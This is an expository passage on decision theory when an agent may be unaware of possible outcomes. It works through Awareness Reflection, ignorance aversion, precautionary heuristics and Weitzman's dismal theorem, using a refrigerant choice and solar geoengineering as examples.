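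The engineer's bets show which of these describes her, since she will accept worse terms when betting on a further discovery if she has come to think it more likely. Karni and Vierø suggest that exploring the Earth left fewer regions to discover, whereas learning the structure of DNA opened up new questions. Their axioms do not determine which kind of discovery ozone loss was. A theorist can use them to measure how ignorant the engineer feels after each discovery, but not to work out how ignorant she ought to feel.

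### Planning over many periods

*An intertemporal model of growing awareness* (Vierø 2021) extends the theory to an agent who may make discoveries in each of several periods. The number of possible histories grows quickly. With two acts and one listed outcome, four things can happen in the first period: neither act reveals a new outcome, only the first does, only the second does, or both do. The agent's list then has one, two, two or three outcomes, and the second period has 4, 9, 9 or 16 possible results. There are therefore 4 + 9 + 9 + 16 = 38 two-period histories, and 618 three-period histories. A standard tree with four branches at every step would have 16 and 64.

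No agent can write a complete plan for such a tree that she will still want to follow later, because she can describe her later options only as "whatever I have found by then". Vierø therefore requires only forward-looking consistency. The agent makes the best plan she can describe, using an estimate of her future utility function. She may abandon the plan after a discovery, but she still thinks it was right given what she was aware of when she made it. One axiom keeps the problem manageable by letting her lump unknown outcomes together.

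The paper applies the model to an investor who holds an asset whose dividends may take values she has never considered. Each discovery changes what she expects to consume later, which changes what the asset is worth to her today. Prices and price forecasts therefore fluctuate more than they would if her awareness never grew.

Both theories, however, assume a fixed set of acts. The engineer can expect ammonia and CFC to have unlisted effects, but the theorems do not represent a suspicion that somebody will invent a better refrigerant.

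### Awareness Reflection

Vierø's agent knows that her attitudes may change. Steele and Stefánsson argue that she should not expect her probabilities to change in a particular direction. Their principle, *Awareness Reflection*, applies when she predicts that she will become more aware and that nothing else about her will change. Let $R$ be the proposition that she will then give $A$ a probability of $r$. The principle is

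$$P(A \mid R) = r.$$

If she is sure that her later probability for $A$ will be one of $r_1, \dots, r_n$, and $R_i$ is the proposition that it will be $r_i$, it follows that

$$P(A) = P(R_1)\,r_1 + \dots + P(R_n)\,r_n.$$

Her probability now must therefore equal the average of the probabilities she expects to have later. An engineer who gives an ammonia leak a probability of 0.1, but is sure she will give it 0.15 once she knows more, should move to 0.15 now, because she has no reason to distrust a later self who differs from her only in being more aware.

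The principle does allow her to expect a change whose direction she can't predict. She may give a leak a probability of 0.1 because she thinks that probability is equally likely to become 0.05 or 0.15. She is then certain that her odds will change, so she plans to violate reverse Bayesianism, but she satisfies Awareness Reflection.

The argument for the principle uses a Dutch book, a set of bets that an agent considers fair one by one but that together guarantee her a loss. Let $A$ be "CFC does serious harm", and let $R$ be "once I know more about CFC's possible effects, I will give serious harm a probability of 0.2". Suppose the engineer now gives $R$ a probability of 0.5 and gives $A$ a probability of 0.4 conditional on $R$, although the principle requires 0.2. A bookmaker who knows these probabilities sells her three bets.

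| Bet | Price | What she wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | \$20 | \$100 if $R$ is true and CFC does serious harm |
| 2 | \$20 | \$40 if $R$ is false |
| 3 | \$10 | \$20 if $R$ is true |

Each bet's price equals its expected winnings under her present probabilities, so she pays \$50 for all three. If $R$ turns out to be false, she wins \$40 on bet 2, for a net loss of \$10.

If $R$ is true, she wins \$20 on bet 3 and now gives serious harm a probability of 0.2. The bookmaker offers her \$20 for a fourth bet, in which she must pay him \$100 if CFC does serious harm. She considers this fair and accepts. If CFC does serious harm, she owes him the \$100 she wins on bet 1, and otherwise neither bet pays. Either way, she has received \$40 for her \$50 and again lost \$10. In general, she loses $P(R)\,(P(A \mid R) - r)$ for every dollar at stake on $A$. If $P(A \mid R)$ were lower than $r$, the bookmaker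 would take the other side of each bet.

Steele and Stefánsson argue that a Dutch book can apply even to discoveries the agent cannot foresee, because the bets concern only a proposition she already understands and her own later opinion of it.

A similar principle applies to preferences. Suppose the engineer prefers CFC now but predicts that she will prefer ammonia once she is more aware. She should then be willing to pay for a contract that commits her to CFC, which means paying to act on less knowledge instead of more. Binding oneself can be reasonable when one expects to know less later. In Steele and Stefánsson's example, a father of toddlers has a vasectomy because he expects to forget what the sleepless nights were like.

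### What the principle cannot rule out

Awareness Reflection applies only to an engineer who expects discoveries, has an opinion about what her later probabilities will be, and does not expect the experience to distort her judgment. Steele and Stefánsson grant that these conditions may rarely hold.

Even where they do hold, the principle only relates her present opinions to her present forecast of her later ones. If an engineer gives an unlisted effect of CFC a one-in-a-million chance and expects to remain equally confident, the bookmaker cannot exploit her. She does not violate the principle if she then learns about ozone loss and revises her probabilities in a way she did not predict.

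The same limitation affects the utility of the unknown. The philosopher Laurie Paul argues that some decisions lie beyond rational choice because nobody can know what the resulting experience is like before having it. Becoming a parent is the standard example. Steele and Stefánsson (2022), in *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*, agree that such an experience is a radical change and describe it as awareness growth. A prospective parent does not know what the possible experiences are, let alone which one she will have.

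They deny that this prevents her from choosing rationally. An observer could infer from her preferences how she values the unknown part of parenthood, but Paul wants to know what *reason* she could have for valuing it that way. Steele and Stefánsson answer with a version of Awareness Reflection for values. For example, if she thinks there is a 60% chance that she would later value this unknown part at 80 and a 40% chance that she would value it at −20, then it should be worth 40 to her now. This simple average assumes that only her values will change, not her probabilities for the events themselves. She can estimate how highly she would rate an experience without knowing how it would feel, for instance by observing parents who are otherwise like her.

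Parenthood may also change her fundamental values. Steele and Stefánsson say she should then defer only to later selves she regards as more enlightened. This avoids deferring to a stranger, but the answer then depends on her present view of enlightenment. Someone who regards contented parents as deluded could discount everything they say.

Paul suggests valuing the discovery for its own sake. Karni and Vierø similarly interpret the utility of the unknown as fear or excitement. Steele and Stefánsson call this a last resort, because it replaces the unknown outcome with the agent's feelings about being surprised. They would rather the engineer looked at similar past decisions and asked how good or bad the surprises turned out to be. This is better advice for her, because her feelings about surprises have no effect on the ozone layer. But the theorem holds on either interpretation, and past surprises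 may not be enough to settle her choice. Suppose she gives an unlisted effect a 1% chance. She should choose CFC if she expects that she would come to rate the effect at −10 and ammonia if she expects to rate it at −1000, and both forecasts satisfy Awareness Reflection.

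## Walker–Dietz and Grant–Quiggin: leaving expected utility when surprises are expected

An agent in Karni and Vierø's theory can fear the unknown and still maximise expected utility, because she assigns the unknown its own utility. Other economists think that an agent who expects surprises may have good reason to stop maximising expected utility. Walker and Dietz's *A representation result for choice under conscious unawareness* (2018) allows her to dislike options she does not understand. Grant and Quiggin's *Bounded Awareness, Heuristics and the Precautionary Principle* (2012) allows her to rule out some options before she calculates anything. Either approach could have led the engineer of 1930 to choose ammonia, but each has drawbacks that expected utility avoids.

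### The oil trader's bets

Walker and Dietz imagine a trader who can buy oil futures at \$100 a barrel. The only thing she can think of that might affect the price in six months is whether there is peace or war in the Middle East. If there is peace, she thinks the price could be anything from \$70 to \$115, and if there is war, anything from \$85 to \$130. She concludes that the price must also depend on factors she hasn't thought of.

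She can also bet on a horse, Mighty Monty, who has had tendinitis. She is sure he will win if he has recovered and lose if he hasn't. In Walker and Dietz's terminology, she *understands* the horse bets, because the states on her list determine their payoffs, but she does not understand bets on oil.

The table shows four bets. "High" means that oil is above \$110 in six months, and "low" means that it is not.

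| Bet | Monty wins, oil high | Monty wins, oil low | Monty loses, oil high | Monty loses, oil low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On Monty winning | \$100 | \$100 | 0 | 0 |
| On high oil | \$100 | 0 | \$100 | 0 |
| On Monty losing | 0 | 0 | \$100 | \$100 |
| On low oil | 0 | \$100 | 0 | \$100 |

The trader would rather bet on Monty winning than on high oil, and on Monty losing than on low oil. These preferences violate the sure-thing principle, Savage's P2. The bets on Monty winning and on high oil pay the same in the first and last columns. If we change those shared payments to nothing in the first column and \$100 in the last, the bet on Monty winning becomes the bet on low oil, and the bet on high oil becomes the bet on Monty losing. Under the principle, this change should not affect her preference, so she ought to prefer low oil to Monty losing. No probabilities fit her choices either, because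 Monty's winning would have to be both more and less probable than high oil.

She chooses the horse in both cases because she prefers bets she understands. The argument for the sure-thing principle relies on comparing bets column by column, but whether she understands a bet depends on the whole bet.

The example resembles one by Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are green or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone may prefer betting on red to betting on green, but prefer betting on "green or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow", which violates the same principle. Ellsberg's gambler is unsure of the probabilities but knows what each bet pays for each colour, whereas the trader is unsure what an oil bet pays in the states on her list.

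A critic can object that the agent knows what every bet pays in every column. Walker and Dietz reply that "oil is above \$110" only restates that the futures have paid more than a certain amount. They say it does not describe a state, and that the agent can't tell which prices are possible. This is a fair account of what she is unaware of, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because the argument for the sure-thing principle needs only columns that exclude one another, cover every case and settle the payments. These columns meet all three conditions.

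### Adding a column for the unlisted

One could also defend expected utility by saying that the table is incomplete. If the trader suspects she has missed something, we should add a column for "something else". Two bets that seemed to agree might differ in that column, and her preferences might then satisfy the sure-thing principle.

This doesn't work for the trader. The four columns already cover every case, and dividing them more finely changes nothing, because in every column exactly one of the two oil bets pays and exactly one of the two horse bets pays. Whatever the probabilities,

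$$EU(\text{high}) + EU(\text{low}) = U(\$100) + U(0) = EU(\text{wins}) + EU(\text{loses}).$$

The two horse bets therefore can't both be better than the oil bets she compares them with. An unlisted event that kept oil cheap would make the bet on high oil worse and the bet on low oil better by the same amount.

The extra column would help if something could stop both oil bets from paying. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the exchange closes and nobody can establish a price, and a 45% chance each of high and low oil prices. A horse bet at even odds is then better than either oil bet. But the trader would then prefer the horse bets because she is worried about getting paid, which is not the reason she gave. Walker and Dietz also define the bet on low oil as paying \$100 minus whatever the bet on high oil pays, so one of them must pay.

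We could instead include her unease in the outcomes, so that winning or losing on a bet she doesn't understand is worse than the same result on a bet she does. The horse and oil bets would then no longer share an outcome in any column, and her preferences wouldn't conflict with the sure-thing principle. But we could excuse almost any violation of the principle this way. In Savage's framework, she would also have to rank an act that gives her the unease of not understanding a bet when she has bet only on the horse.

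The catch-all column does work for simpler preferences. If the trader only refuses to buy oil futures, or the engineer only refuses to use CFC, a bad enough unlisted outcome can explain the refusal. So avoiding an unfamiliar option is not evidence against the sure-thing principle. Preferring the familiar alternative both to a bet and to the opposite bet does conflict with the principle.

Walker and Dietz's theory requires the list of states to be exhaustive. They consider this undemanding because the agent can always add a catch-all state, "none of the above". She would then be unsure what oil futures pay in that state too.

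### Walker and Dietz's theorem

The theory covers ordinary actions, such as buying futures, and also bets on what those actions will pay. The main assumptions are:

- **Expected utility for what she understands.** She maximises expected utility when choosing among lotteries whose chances depend only on which listed state occurs.
- **Independence.** If two bets differ only in one listed state, her preference between them does not depend on what they pay in the other states.
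- **Expected utility within a state.** Given any one listed state, she maximises expected utility over bets on what the actions will pay. In at least one state, some payment is uncertain.
- **State independence.** Her attitude to this uncertainty is the same in every listed state.
- **Reduction.** She treats an action as equivalent to a bet that pays whatever the action pays, and ranks sure payments in each state the same way whether they come from a bet or a lottery.

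Her preferences can therefore violate the sure-thing principle only when uncertainty about the listed states combines with uncertainty about what happens within them. If payments take finitely many values, she ranks acts by

$$V(f) = \sum_s \pi(s)\; u\Bigl(\sum_x \mu_s(f \text{ pays } x)\,\varphi(x)\Bigr).$$

| Parameter | What it measures |
|---|---|
| $\pi(s)$ | How probable she thinks the listed state $s$ is |
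| $\mu_s$ | How probable she thinks each possible set of payments is if $s$ occurs |
| $\varphi$ | Her attitude to uncertainty about payments within a state |
| $v$, where $v(x) = u(\varphi(x))$ | Her attitude to ordinary risk |
| $u$ | How her attitudes to these two kinds of uncertainty differ |

Her preferences uniquely determine $\pi$, and also $\mu_s$ for every state that is not null. She is *ignorance averse* if she prefers a risk she understands to one she doesn't when both give the same overall chances of the same payments. Walker and Dietz prove that she is ignorance averse exactly when $u$ is convex (curves upwards). In their introduction, they describe ignorance aversion as the concavity of $\varphi$, which is equivalent if she is neutral towards ordinary risk.

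We can check the formula with invented numbers. The trader values money linearly, $\varphi(x)$ is $\sqrt{x/100}$, and $u$ squares its input. Peace and war are equally likely, and the chance of high oil is 0.2 in peace and 0.8 in war. Both oil bets then have an overall chance of one-half, but each is worth only

$$0.5 \times 0.2^2 + 0.5 \times 0.8^2 = 0.34,$$

or \$34. If Monty is equally likely to have recovered or not, each horse bet is worth \$50, so the formula produces the trader's preferences.

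For the refrigerants, let utilities run from −1000 to 0, and let $\varphi$ and $u$ again be a square root and a square on that scale. Suppose the engineer thinks CFC has a chance $q$ of an unlisted effect worth −1000, whether or not ammonia would leak. She understands ammonia, which is still worth −10. If $q$ is 0.3%, the expected utility of CFC is about −8, but the formula gives about −11, so she chooses ammonia. The value of $q$ above which she chooses ammonia falls from about 0.5% under expected utility to about 0.25% under the formula.

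Ignorance aversion therefore gives more weight to her suspicions, but she must already have some. The theorem also assumes that every outcome falls within a known range, so she must allow for an outcome as bad as −1000, even if she doesn't know what it could be.

An advantage of the probabilities $\mu_s$ is that they let an agent judge one payment more likely than another within a state, which some earlier theories don't allow. Walker and Dietz consider a policy-maker choosing between cutting emissions by 90% and by 30%, where either policy could have almost any result. Under those earlier theories, she must regard the two cuts as equally good and can't treat a climate that is very sensitive to emissions as bad news.

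A more general version of the theorem lets $\varphi$ vary with the source of uncertainty. For example, an oil trader may prefer betting on oil to betting on a stock index because she feels she knows more about oil, even though she doesn't fully understand either.

### The cost of violating the sure-thing principle

The trader may make plans that she later pays to abandon. Suppose she preferred a bet on Monty losing to a bet on low oil, and took it. She then learns that the outcome is in one of the table's two middle columns, so either Monty wins and oil is low, or Monty loses and oil is high. If she now thinks the first more likely, she will pay, say, \$1 to exchange her bet for the one on low oil. The two bets pay the same in the outer columns, so her plan gives her the payments from the bet on low oil, minus \$1 in the middle columns. She could have taken that bet from the start without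 the fee.

If she thinks the other middle column more likely, the same thing happens with her other choice. She starts with the bet on Monty winning and pays to exchange it for the bet on high oil. She could avoid the fee by keeping her original bet, but then she would be basing her choice on columns she knows to be false.

The formula also gives an odd result when a coin is involved. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the trader gets the bet on high oil or the one on low oil. Her chance of winning \$100 is one-half whatever the oil price turns out to be. If her listed states include how the coin lands, the formula values this arrangement at \$34 but a direct bet on the coin at \$50. She would give up as much as \$16 to bet on the coin directly, even though her chance of winning is the same.

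Once awareness grows, expected utility doesn't guarantee consistent plans either. Vierø's agent may drop a plan after a discovery, and *Open-minded updatelessness* shows that an agent whose awareness grows cannot in general both do what is best from her initial point of view and be safe from exploitation. But the trader can lose money even without discovering anything, because the information that changes her mind was already in her table.

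### Ruling options out before calculating

Grant and Quiggin's agent infers from past surprises that she is probably unaware of something. She may also judge that some options are familiar enough to be safe from surprises. She can then use a *heuristic*, a rule that excludes some options, before choosing the remaining option with the highest expected utility.

One such rule is the precautionary principle. A well-known version, the Wingspread statement of 1998, calls for precautions against threats to health or the environment even when cause and effect are not fully established scientifically. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that every course of action, including regulation and doing nothing, carries some risk, so a strong version of the principle forbids everything.

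Grant and Quiggin avoid this problem by applying the principle only when the agent has a *secure* option, which may carry known risks but is not subject to surprises. In its strong form, the principle then excludes every option subject to unfavourable surprises, meaning that something the agent has not considered could make that option worse than the secure one.

Suppose the engineer regards ammonia as secure because people have used it for decades, and she has seen other new chemicals do unexpected harm. The strong form excludes CFC, so she chooses ammonia without needing a probability or utility for the unlisted effect. If a third, equally familiar refrigerant had an expected utility of −8, she would choose it instead.

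By her own table, this rule can only make her worse off, and choosing ammonia lowers her expected utility by 5 units. Grant and Quiggin therefore evaluate the rule from the point of view of someone who knows the full problem. They call it *ecologically rational* if, from that point of view, it does better than maximising expected utility over the listed possibilities. In the refrigerant example, it does better exactly when the probability of ozone loss is above about 0.5%. The engineer can't calculate whether the rule does better, but she may have evidence from how similar choices turned out.

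The strong form can exclude good options, even investigating CFC first, because if the study found a hazard, she would have paid for it and still ended up with ammonia. Grant and Quiggin find this perverse and propose a modified form, which allows a risky option if she can add a fallback that limits the damage. Suppose a study costs 1 unit and would reveal any serious hazard. If it finds nothing, she uses CFC and is 4 better off than with ammonia. If it finds a hazard, she falls back on ammonia and is 1 worse off. From a fully informed point of view, this plan does better than the strong form if the chance of finding a hazard is below 80%. Grant and Quiggin prove more generally that the modified form does better whenever an unfavourable surprise is less likely than not and the fallback costs less than the gain it protects.

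The modified form depends on the quality of the study. In 1930, researchers would have checked CFCs for risks of poisoning or fire, found none, and cleared them. A fallback also has to be available when the hazard appears, but by the 1970s manufacturers had already put CFCs into billions of aerosol cans.

The agent may also be wrong about which option is secure. In Steele and Stefánsson's hydropower example, a planner who treated imported coal as the secure option could have rejected the hydropower plant as too novel, even though coal carried a climate risk the planner had not listed.

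The principle makes more sense when one party proposes a project and another must approve it. A chemical company that keeps the profits while the public bears the damage has no reason to pay for a study if the regulator will approve the product anyway, since the study could only change the decision to a rejection. If the regulator refuses products that may have unfavourable surprises, the company has to produce evidence before it gets approval. Grant and Quiggin see this as the reason for putting the burden of proof on the proponent.

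### A theorem with surprise states

Grant and Quiggin also have a representation theorem in which caution about surprises is part of the agent's preferences. Each ordinary state has two versions, one that allows surprises and one that doesn't. The known outcomes are sums of money between a worst and a best amount. The agent adds two unforeseen outcomes, one worse than any known outcome and one better, which can occur only in the versions that allow surprises.

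The axioms sort acts into three classes. Any act she thinks might lead to the bad unforeseen outcome ranks below getting the worst known outcome for certain. Any act she thinks might lead to the good unforeseen outcome, but not the bad one, ranks above getting the best known outcome for certain. All other acts fall in between.

To compare two acts in the same class, she replaces the unforeseen outcomes with the worst or best known ones. Each ordinary state $s$ then gives an act $f$ a range of outcomes, from the worse of its two versions to the better, and she averages the utilities of these ranges:

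$$\bar{V}(f) = \sum_s \mu(s)\; u\bigl(\text{worse outcome in } s,\ \text{better outcome in } s\bigr).$$

If surprises make no difference to an act, the range is a single outcome and the formula reduces to expected utility. The agent never gives a surprise a precise probability and thinks the probability could be anything from 0 to 1.

If the engineer suspects that CFC could cause a bad surprise but expects none from ammonia, she chooses ammonia. She would do so however slight her suspicion, and even if ammonia were certain to injure somebody. This is hard to defend as a general rule, because most new products could do unforeseen harm.

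If she suspects both refrigerants to some degree, they fall into the same class, and the theorem replaces the unforeseen harm from each with an injury, at −100. If she values a range at its midpoint, ammonia is worth 0.1 × (−100) + 0.9 × (−50), or −55, and CFC is worth −52.5. She therefore chooses CFC, no matter how much more she distrusts it than ammonia.

Walker and Dietz describe another precautionary theory, by the economist Alon, in which the agent adds one unforeseen state and assumes that each act leads to its own worst listed outcome there. This makes CFC look even better, because its worst listed outcome is −5, while ammonia's is −100. Caution based on listed outcomes favours the option with the mildest known risks, which in 1930 was CFC.

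### Unawareness as a source of ambiguity

Unawareness can also leave an agent with a set of probabilities instead of a single one. *Ambiguity and awareness* (Grant, Guerdjikova and Quiggin 2020) gives the example of a policy-maker facing an epidemic. She can impose a quarantine, which has an 80% chance of success, or run a cheap hygiene campaign. A successful quarantine is worth 0.5, a successful campaign 1, and an uncontrolled epidemic 0.

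The campaign's success depends on whether people comply, which she has considered, and on household size, which she has not. It has a 7/11 chance of working if households are small and a 9/26 chance if they are large. Trials in different countries have given results too far apart to be due to chance, but she doesn't know why. She therefore considers every probability between 9/26 (about 35%) and 7/11 (about 64%).

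Suppose she follows the *maxmin* rule, which evaluates each option by its lowest expected utility on any probability in her set. The campaign is worth about 0.35 and the quarantine 0.4, so she chooses the quarantine. If she then learns that household size matters, and that the chance of small households is 11/24, the campaign's probability of success becomes

$$\tfrac{11}{24} \times \tfrac{7}{11} + \tfrac{13}{24} \times \tfrac{9}{26} = \tfrac{23}{48},$$

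or about 48%, and she prefers the campaign. Her caution had excluded the better option.

In general, Grant and colleagues start from the single probability distribution that a fully aware version of the agent would have. They condition it on each combination of the facts that the actual agent has not considered. The resulting distributions, and all averages of them, make up her set. The key axiom, a version of the sure-thing principle, is that she prefers one act to another under every distribution in her set exactly when her fully aware self would prefer it given each combination of the unconsidered facts. As her awareness grows, her set shrinks, and with full awareness she is an ordinary expected utility maximiser. Until then, the maxmin rule may lead her to violate the sure-thing principle, as Ellsberg's gambler does.

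This kind of ambiguity would not have protected the engineer. It represents unconsidered facts that change the probabilities of listed states, but the outcomes of her acts can depend only on facts she has considered. If ozone loss is independent of ammonia leaks, her probability of a leak is 0.1 whether or not ozone loss occurs, and CFC still yields −5. Ambiguity could even count against ammonia. If the probability of a leak is 0.02 or 0.18, depending on some unconsidered property of the seals, the maxmin rule values ammonia at −18.

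Discoveries can also create ambiguity. In *Ambiguity under growing awareness* (Dominiak and Tserenjigmid, 2022), an agent who starts as an expected utility maximiser may follow the maxmin rule after a discovery adds new states. The old states keep their relative probabilities and remain unambiguous, but the new ones may be ambiguous. *Learning under unawareness* (2022) also treats newly learned states as ambiguous at first, but the ambiguity fades as evidence accumulates.

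This fits the refrigerant example better than a set that shrinks with every discovery. Grant and colleagues' policy-maker learns the probability of small households when she learns that household size matters, but in 1974 there was no agreed probability of ozone loss. An engineer who put that probability between 0.1% and 2% would value CFC at −24.9 under the maxmin rule and choose ammonia. Her predecessor in 1930, who had a single probability for each listed state, would still have chosen CFC.

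## Solar geoengineering: expected value when the worst outcome may be unlisted

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting a little sunlight back into space, but nobody has tried it on anything like the scale required. A cautious engineer in 1930 could choose ammonia, a refrigerant people had used for decades, but governments wary of solar geoengineering have no such familiar alternative. Without it, the planet may go on warming, which could also bring surprises. Expected utility theory can take account of unlisted outcomes on both sides, but the answer then depends mainly on numbers for which there is little evidence.

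### What scientists know about stratospheric aerosols

The best-studied method, stratospheric aerosol injection, would release reflective particles into the stratosphere, as large volcanic eruptions do. According to the University of Exeter, aerosol injection would be more feasible to scale up than the main rival method, brightening low clouds over the sea.

The Royal Society's *Solar radiation modification* (2025), a briefing by Britain's national academy of sciences, reviews the evidence, most of which comes from climate models. A globally coordinated programme could lower average temperatures and so limit sea-level rise, wildfires and extreme rainfall. It would not stop carbon dioxide from acidifying the oceans, and it would reduce average rainfall more than the same cooling from lower greenhouse gas concentrations would. Because the particles used to reflect sunlight don't stay in the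 air for long, governments might have to keep replacing them for decades or centuries. If they stopped suddenly, the masked warming would return within ten to twenty years, probably too fast for many ecosystems to adapt.

Scientists do not know how much aerosol a given amount of cooling would take, or where rainfall patterns might get worse. They are also unsure how the ozone layer, ocean currents, ice and ecosystems would respond. They might need decades to detect the effect on surface temperatures confidently.

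These are gaps in knowledge about effects that scientists have already listed. Steele and Stefánsson also think that solar geoengineering on the scale needed to combat climate change is bound to have at least one side effect that nobody can yet describe. They think there may also be some unknown possibility, inconsistent with everything on the present list, that would make the results much better or much worse.

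Volcanoes provide evidence about only some unlisted effects. An eruption is a single pulse whose particles fall out within a few years. If such a pulse had a quick and catastrophic side effect, people would probably have noticed. But they could have missed a harm that builds up over decades of continuous injection, as they missed the harm from CFCs for four decades.

### A column for the unlisted

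Steele and Stefánsson represent the decision in a table with a column for each listed event and one more, headed "??", for a subjective catch-all. The version below uses invented events and numbers, and assumes that injections continue as planned.

| | Strong cooling, small rainfall shifts | Strong cooling, large rainfall shifts | Weak cooling | Something unlisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, given the listed events | 60% | 20% | 20% | |
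| Deploy | −17 | −26 | −23 | ? |
| Do not deploy | −30 | −30 | −30 | ? |

Deployment is better in every listed column. Given that one of the listed events occurs, the expected utility is −20 for deploying and −30 for not deploying.

A policy-maker can accept all of this and still reject deployment without violating the sure-thing principle, because she doesn't regard the listed events as exhaustive. Let $p$ be her probability for the last column, and let $L$ be how much worse she expects deployment to be than the alternative in that column. The overall advantage of deployment is

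$$10(1-p) - pL,$$

which is zero when $L = 10(1-p)/p$. At a probability of 1%, an unlisted loss of 990 cancels the advantage. At 10%, a loss of 90 is enough. A 1% chance always requires a loss 99 times as large as the listed advantage.

Steele and Stefánsson argue that a policy-maker can maximise expected utility and still be cautious about what she doesn't know, provided that the calculation includes the last column. If she rejects deployment and her preferences satisfy the axioms, we can infer that her $pL$ is at least $10(1-p)$. Karni and Vierø similarly infer the utility of the unknown from an agent's choices.

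This shows that rejecting deployment can be coherent, but not that it is wise. For any positive $p$, rejection is better at some values of $L$ and deployment is better at others. The policy-maker could base her estimate on past surprises, as Steele and Stefánsson recommend, but she would still have to choose which technologies to compare. Reflective particles in the stratosphere resemble CFCs in some respects and volcanic ash clouds in others, and the two comparisons suggest very different losses.

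### Unlisted losses from not deploying

So far the policy-maker has worried only about surprises from aerosols. Warming could also have effects that nobody has listed, and deployment might prevent some of them. Suppose there is a probability $r$ of an unlisted harm from warming, and that not deploying is then worse than deploying by $M$. If the two kinds of surprise do not occur together, the advantage of deployment becomes

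$$10(1-p-r) - pL + rM.$$

| Unlisted harm from aerosols | Unlisted harm from warming | Advantage of deployment |
|---|---|---|
| 1% chance of losing 2000 | None | −10.1 |
| 1% chance of losing 2000 | 1% chance of losing 1000 | −0.2 |
| 1% chance of losing 2000 | 1% chance of losing 2000 | 9.8 |
| 1% chance of losing 2000 | 3% chance of losing 1000 | 19.6 |

The policy-maker is equally worried about aerosols in every row, but her best choice changes. Someone who counts only the surprises that might follow from acting will always get the result in the first row, and may mistake it for caution. Grant and Quiggin's precautionary principle doesn't settle the choice, because it applies only when some option is secure against surprises.

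$M$ measures only the harm that deployment would prevent. If warming had a 1% chance of an unlisted harm of 2000, but aerosols would prevent only half of that harm, $M$ would be 1000 and the second row would apply again. $M$ could be negative if an unlisted effect of warming were worse when the warming returned suddenly after injections stopped.

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman wrote that aerosols might be a cheap and effective emergency response to extreme warming, but with "largely unknown and conceivably nasty unintended consequences". He called for much more research into those consequences and did not recommend aerosols as a first line of defence.

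### A hidden factor behind every event

Steele and Stefánsson's method assigns a value to the "??" column by comparing the policy-maker's preference given the listed events with her overall preference. The method fails if she suspects a hidden factor that would split every listed event, a split they call a complete refinement.

Suppose two officials both think deployment is better by 10 given the listed events. The first makes no allowance for hidden factors. The second thinks deployment would be better by 15 if nothing were hidden, and subtracts 5 for what she may have missed. Both can choose using the overall figure of 10, and they have the same ranking of all the options they can describe. So neither an observer nor the officials themselves can tell from these preferences alone whether either official has made an allowance for hidden factors, or how large it is.

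The method works again if the hidden factor affects only part of an event. In Steele and Stefánsson's example, aerosols cause severe smog. The policy-maker can describe one version of this event, in which natural systems otherwise work as they do now, and suspects that there are others. To add invented numbers, suppose she thinks deployment is better by 2 given smog, but better by 6 given smog with everything else normal. If she gives the unspecified versions a 10% chance, given smog, their value $x$ must satisfy

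$$0.9 \times 6 + 0.1x = 2,$$

so she expects deployment to be worse by 34 in those versions.

She might try the same approach with a complete refinement, by supposing that the hidden factor makes no difference to her choice. Each event would then have a harmless version to serve as a benchmark. This seems reasonable for a factor that can be absent, such as damage to the ozone layer. It makes less sense for a factor that always has some value, such as the level of language in a film.

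The limit matters because, if we read the 1930 engineer's list literally, ozone loss was a complete refinement. Even if she had suspected that something like it was missing, her preferences given each state would already have included any allowance she made for it.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

A planner could try to avoid the "??" column by describing outcomes only in terms of consumption, people's material standard of living. Every catastrophe, foreseen or not, would fall between present consumption and zero. This makes the list of outcomes complete, but the planner now needs probabilities for losses larger than any people have experienced. Weitzman's *dismal theorem* shows that these losses can dominate the calculation.

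The theorem combines two assumptions. One is about utility. Economists often use the function

$$U(C) = \frac{C^{1-\eta}}{1-\eta},$$

where $C$ is consumption and $\eta$ is called relative risk aversion. Marginal utility, the value of a little extra consumption, is then $C^{-\eta}$. If $\eta$ is 2 and present consumption is 1, a little extra consumption is worth four times as much to people whose consumption has halved, and 10,000 times as much to people whose consumption has fallen to 1%. As consumption approaches zero, marginal utility rises without limit.

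The other assumption concerns what the planner can learn. Let $y$ be the logarithm of future consumption. Suppose $y$ follows a bell-shaped normal distribution, but the planner doesn't know how wide the bell is and has to estimate it from a finite number of observations. Since she cannot rule out a very wide bell, she averages over all possible widths. The result is a Student-t distribution, which looks much like a normal distribution but has *fat tails*, meaning that the probability of extreme outcomes shrinks more slowly than exponentially.

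Marginal utility is $e^{-\eta y}$, so it grows exponentially as $y$ falls, while the probability shrinks only like a power of $y$. Exponential growth always wins in the end, and expected marginal utility is infinite:

$$\int e^{-\eta y} f(y)\,dy = \infty.$$

More data would make the tail thinner, but the total would remain infinite with any finite amount of data. Taken literally, the result implies that people today should give up almost everything they have to provide a little more consumption in the future.

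Weitzman did not recommend that, and instead set a floor under consumption to get a finite answer. The floor depends on $\lambda$, the rate at which society would trade consumption for a lower risk of its own destruction. $\lambda$ is analogous to the value economists put on preventing one death. When $\eta$ is 2, the floor is $1/(1+\lambda)$. The formal version of the theorem is that expected marginal utility grows without limit as $\lambda$ does.

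One of Weitzman's examples shows how much depends on $\lambda$. If destruction has a utility of 0 and $\eta$ is 2, the utility of consuming $C$ is $1 + \lambda - 1/C$. Let $\lambda$ be 1000 and present consumption be 1, so that present utility is 1000. A 0.5% chance of destruction reduces this to 995. Giving up five-sixths of consumption, or about 83%, would also reduce it to 1001 − 6 = 995, so a society should be willing to give up that much to remove the risk. If $\lambda$ is 100 instead, the same calculation gives one-third. Weitzman thought 100 was a rough figure for an individual life and that the figure for civilisation was presumably much higher, but nobody knows how much higher.

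The theorem does not help anyone choose between two options that both have fat tails. If warming and aerosols each have an infinite expected loss, the difference between those expected losses is undefined. Weitzman asked how to compare the fat tail of climate change with the fat tails of proposed solutions such as geoengineering, and said he did not know the answer.

### Nordhaus's reply and bounded utility

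Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, objects that the theorem contains no policies. If the worst asteroids would hit the Earth whatever anyone did, they should not affect our decisions, however large the expected loss. A decision should depend on how much each option changes the probability and severity of the extreme outcomes.

He also thinks the utility function is unrealistic. Suppose \$10 trillion would deflect an asteroid that might reduce consumption to zero. With this utility function, the world should pay even if the probability of a collision were $10^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. Real societies accept tiny risks of ruin when removing them would be extremely expensive.

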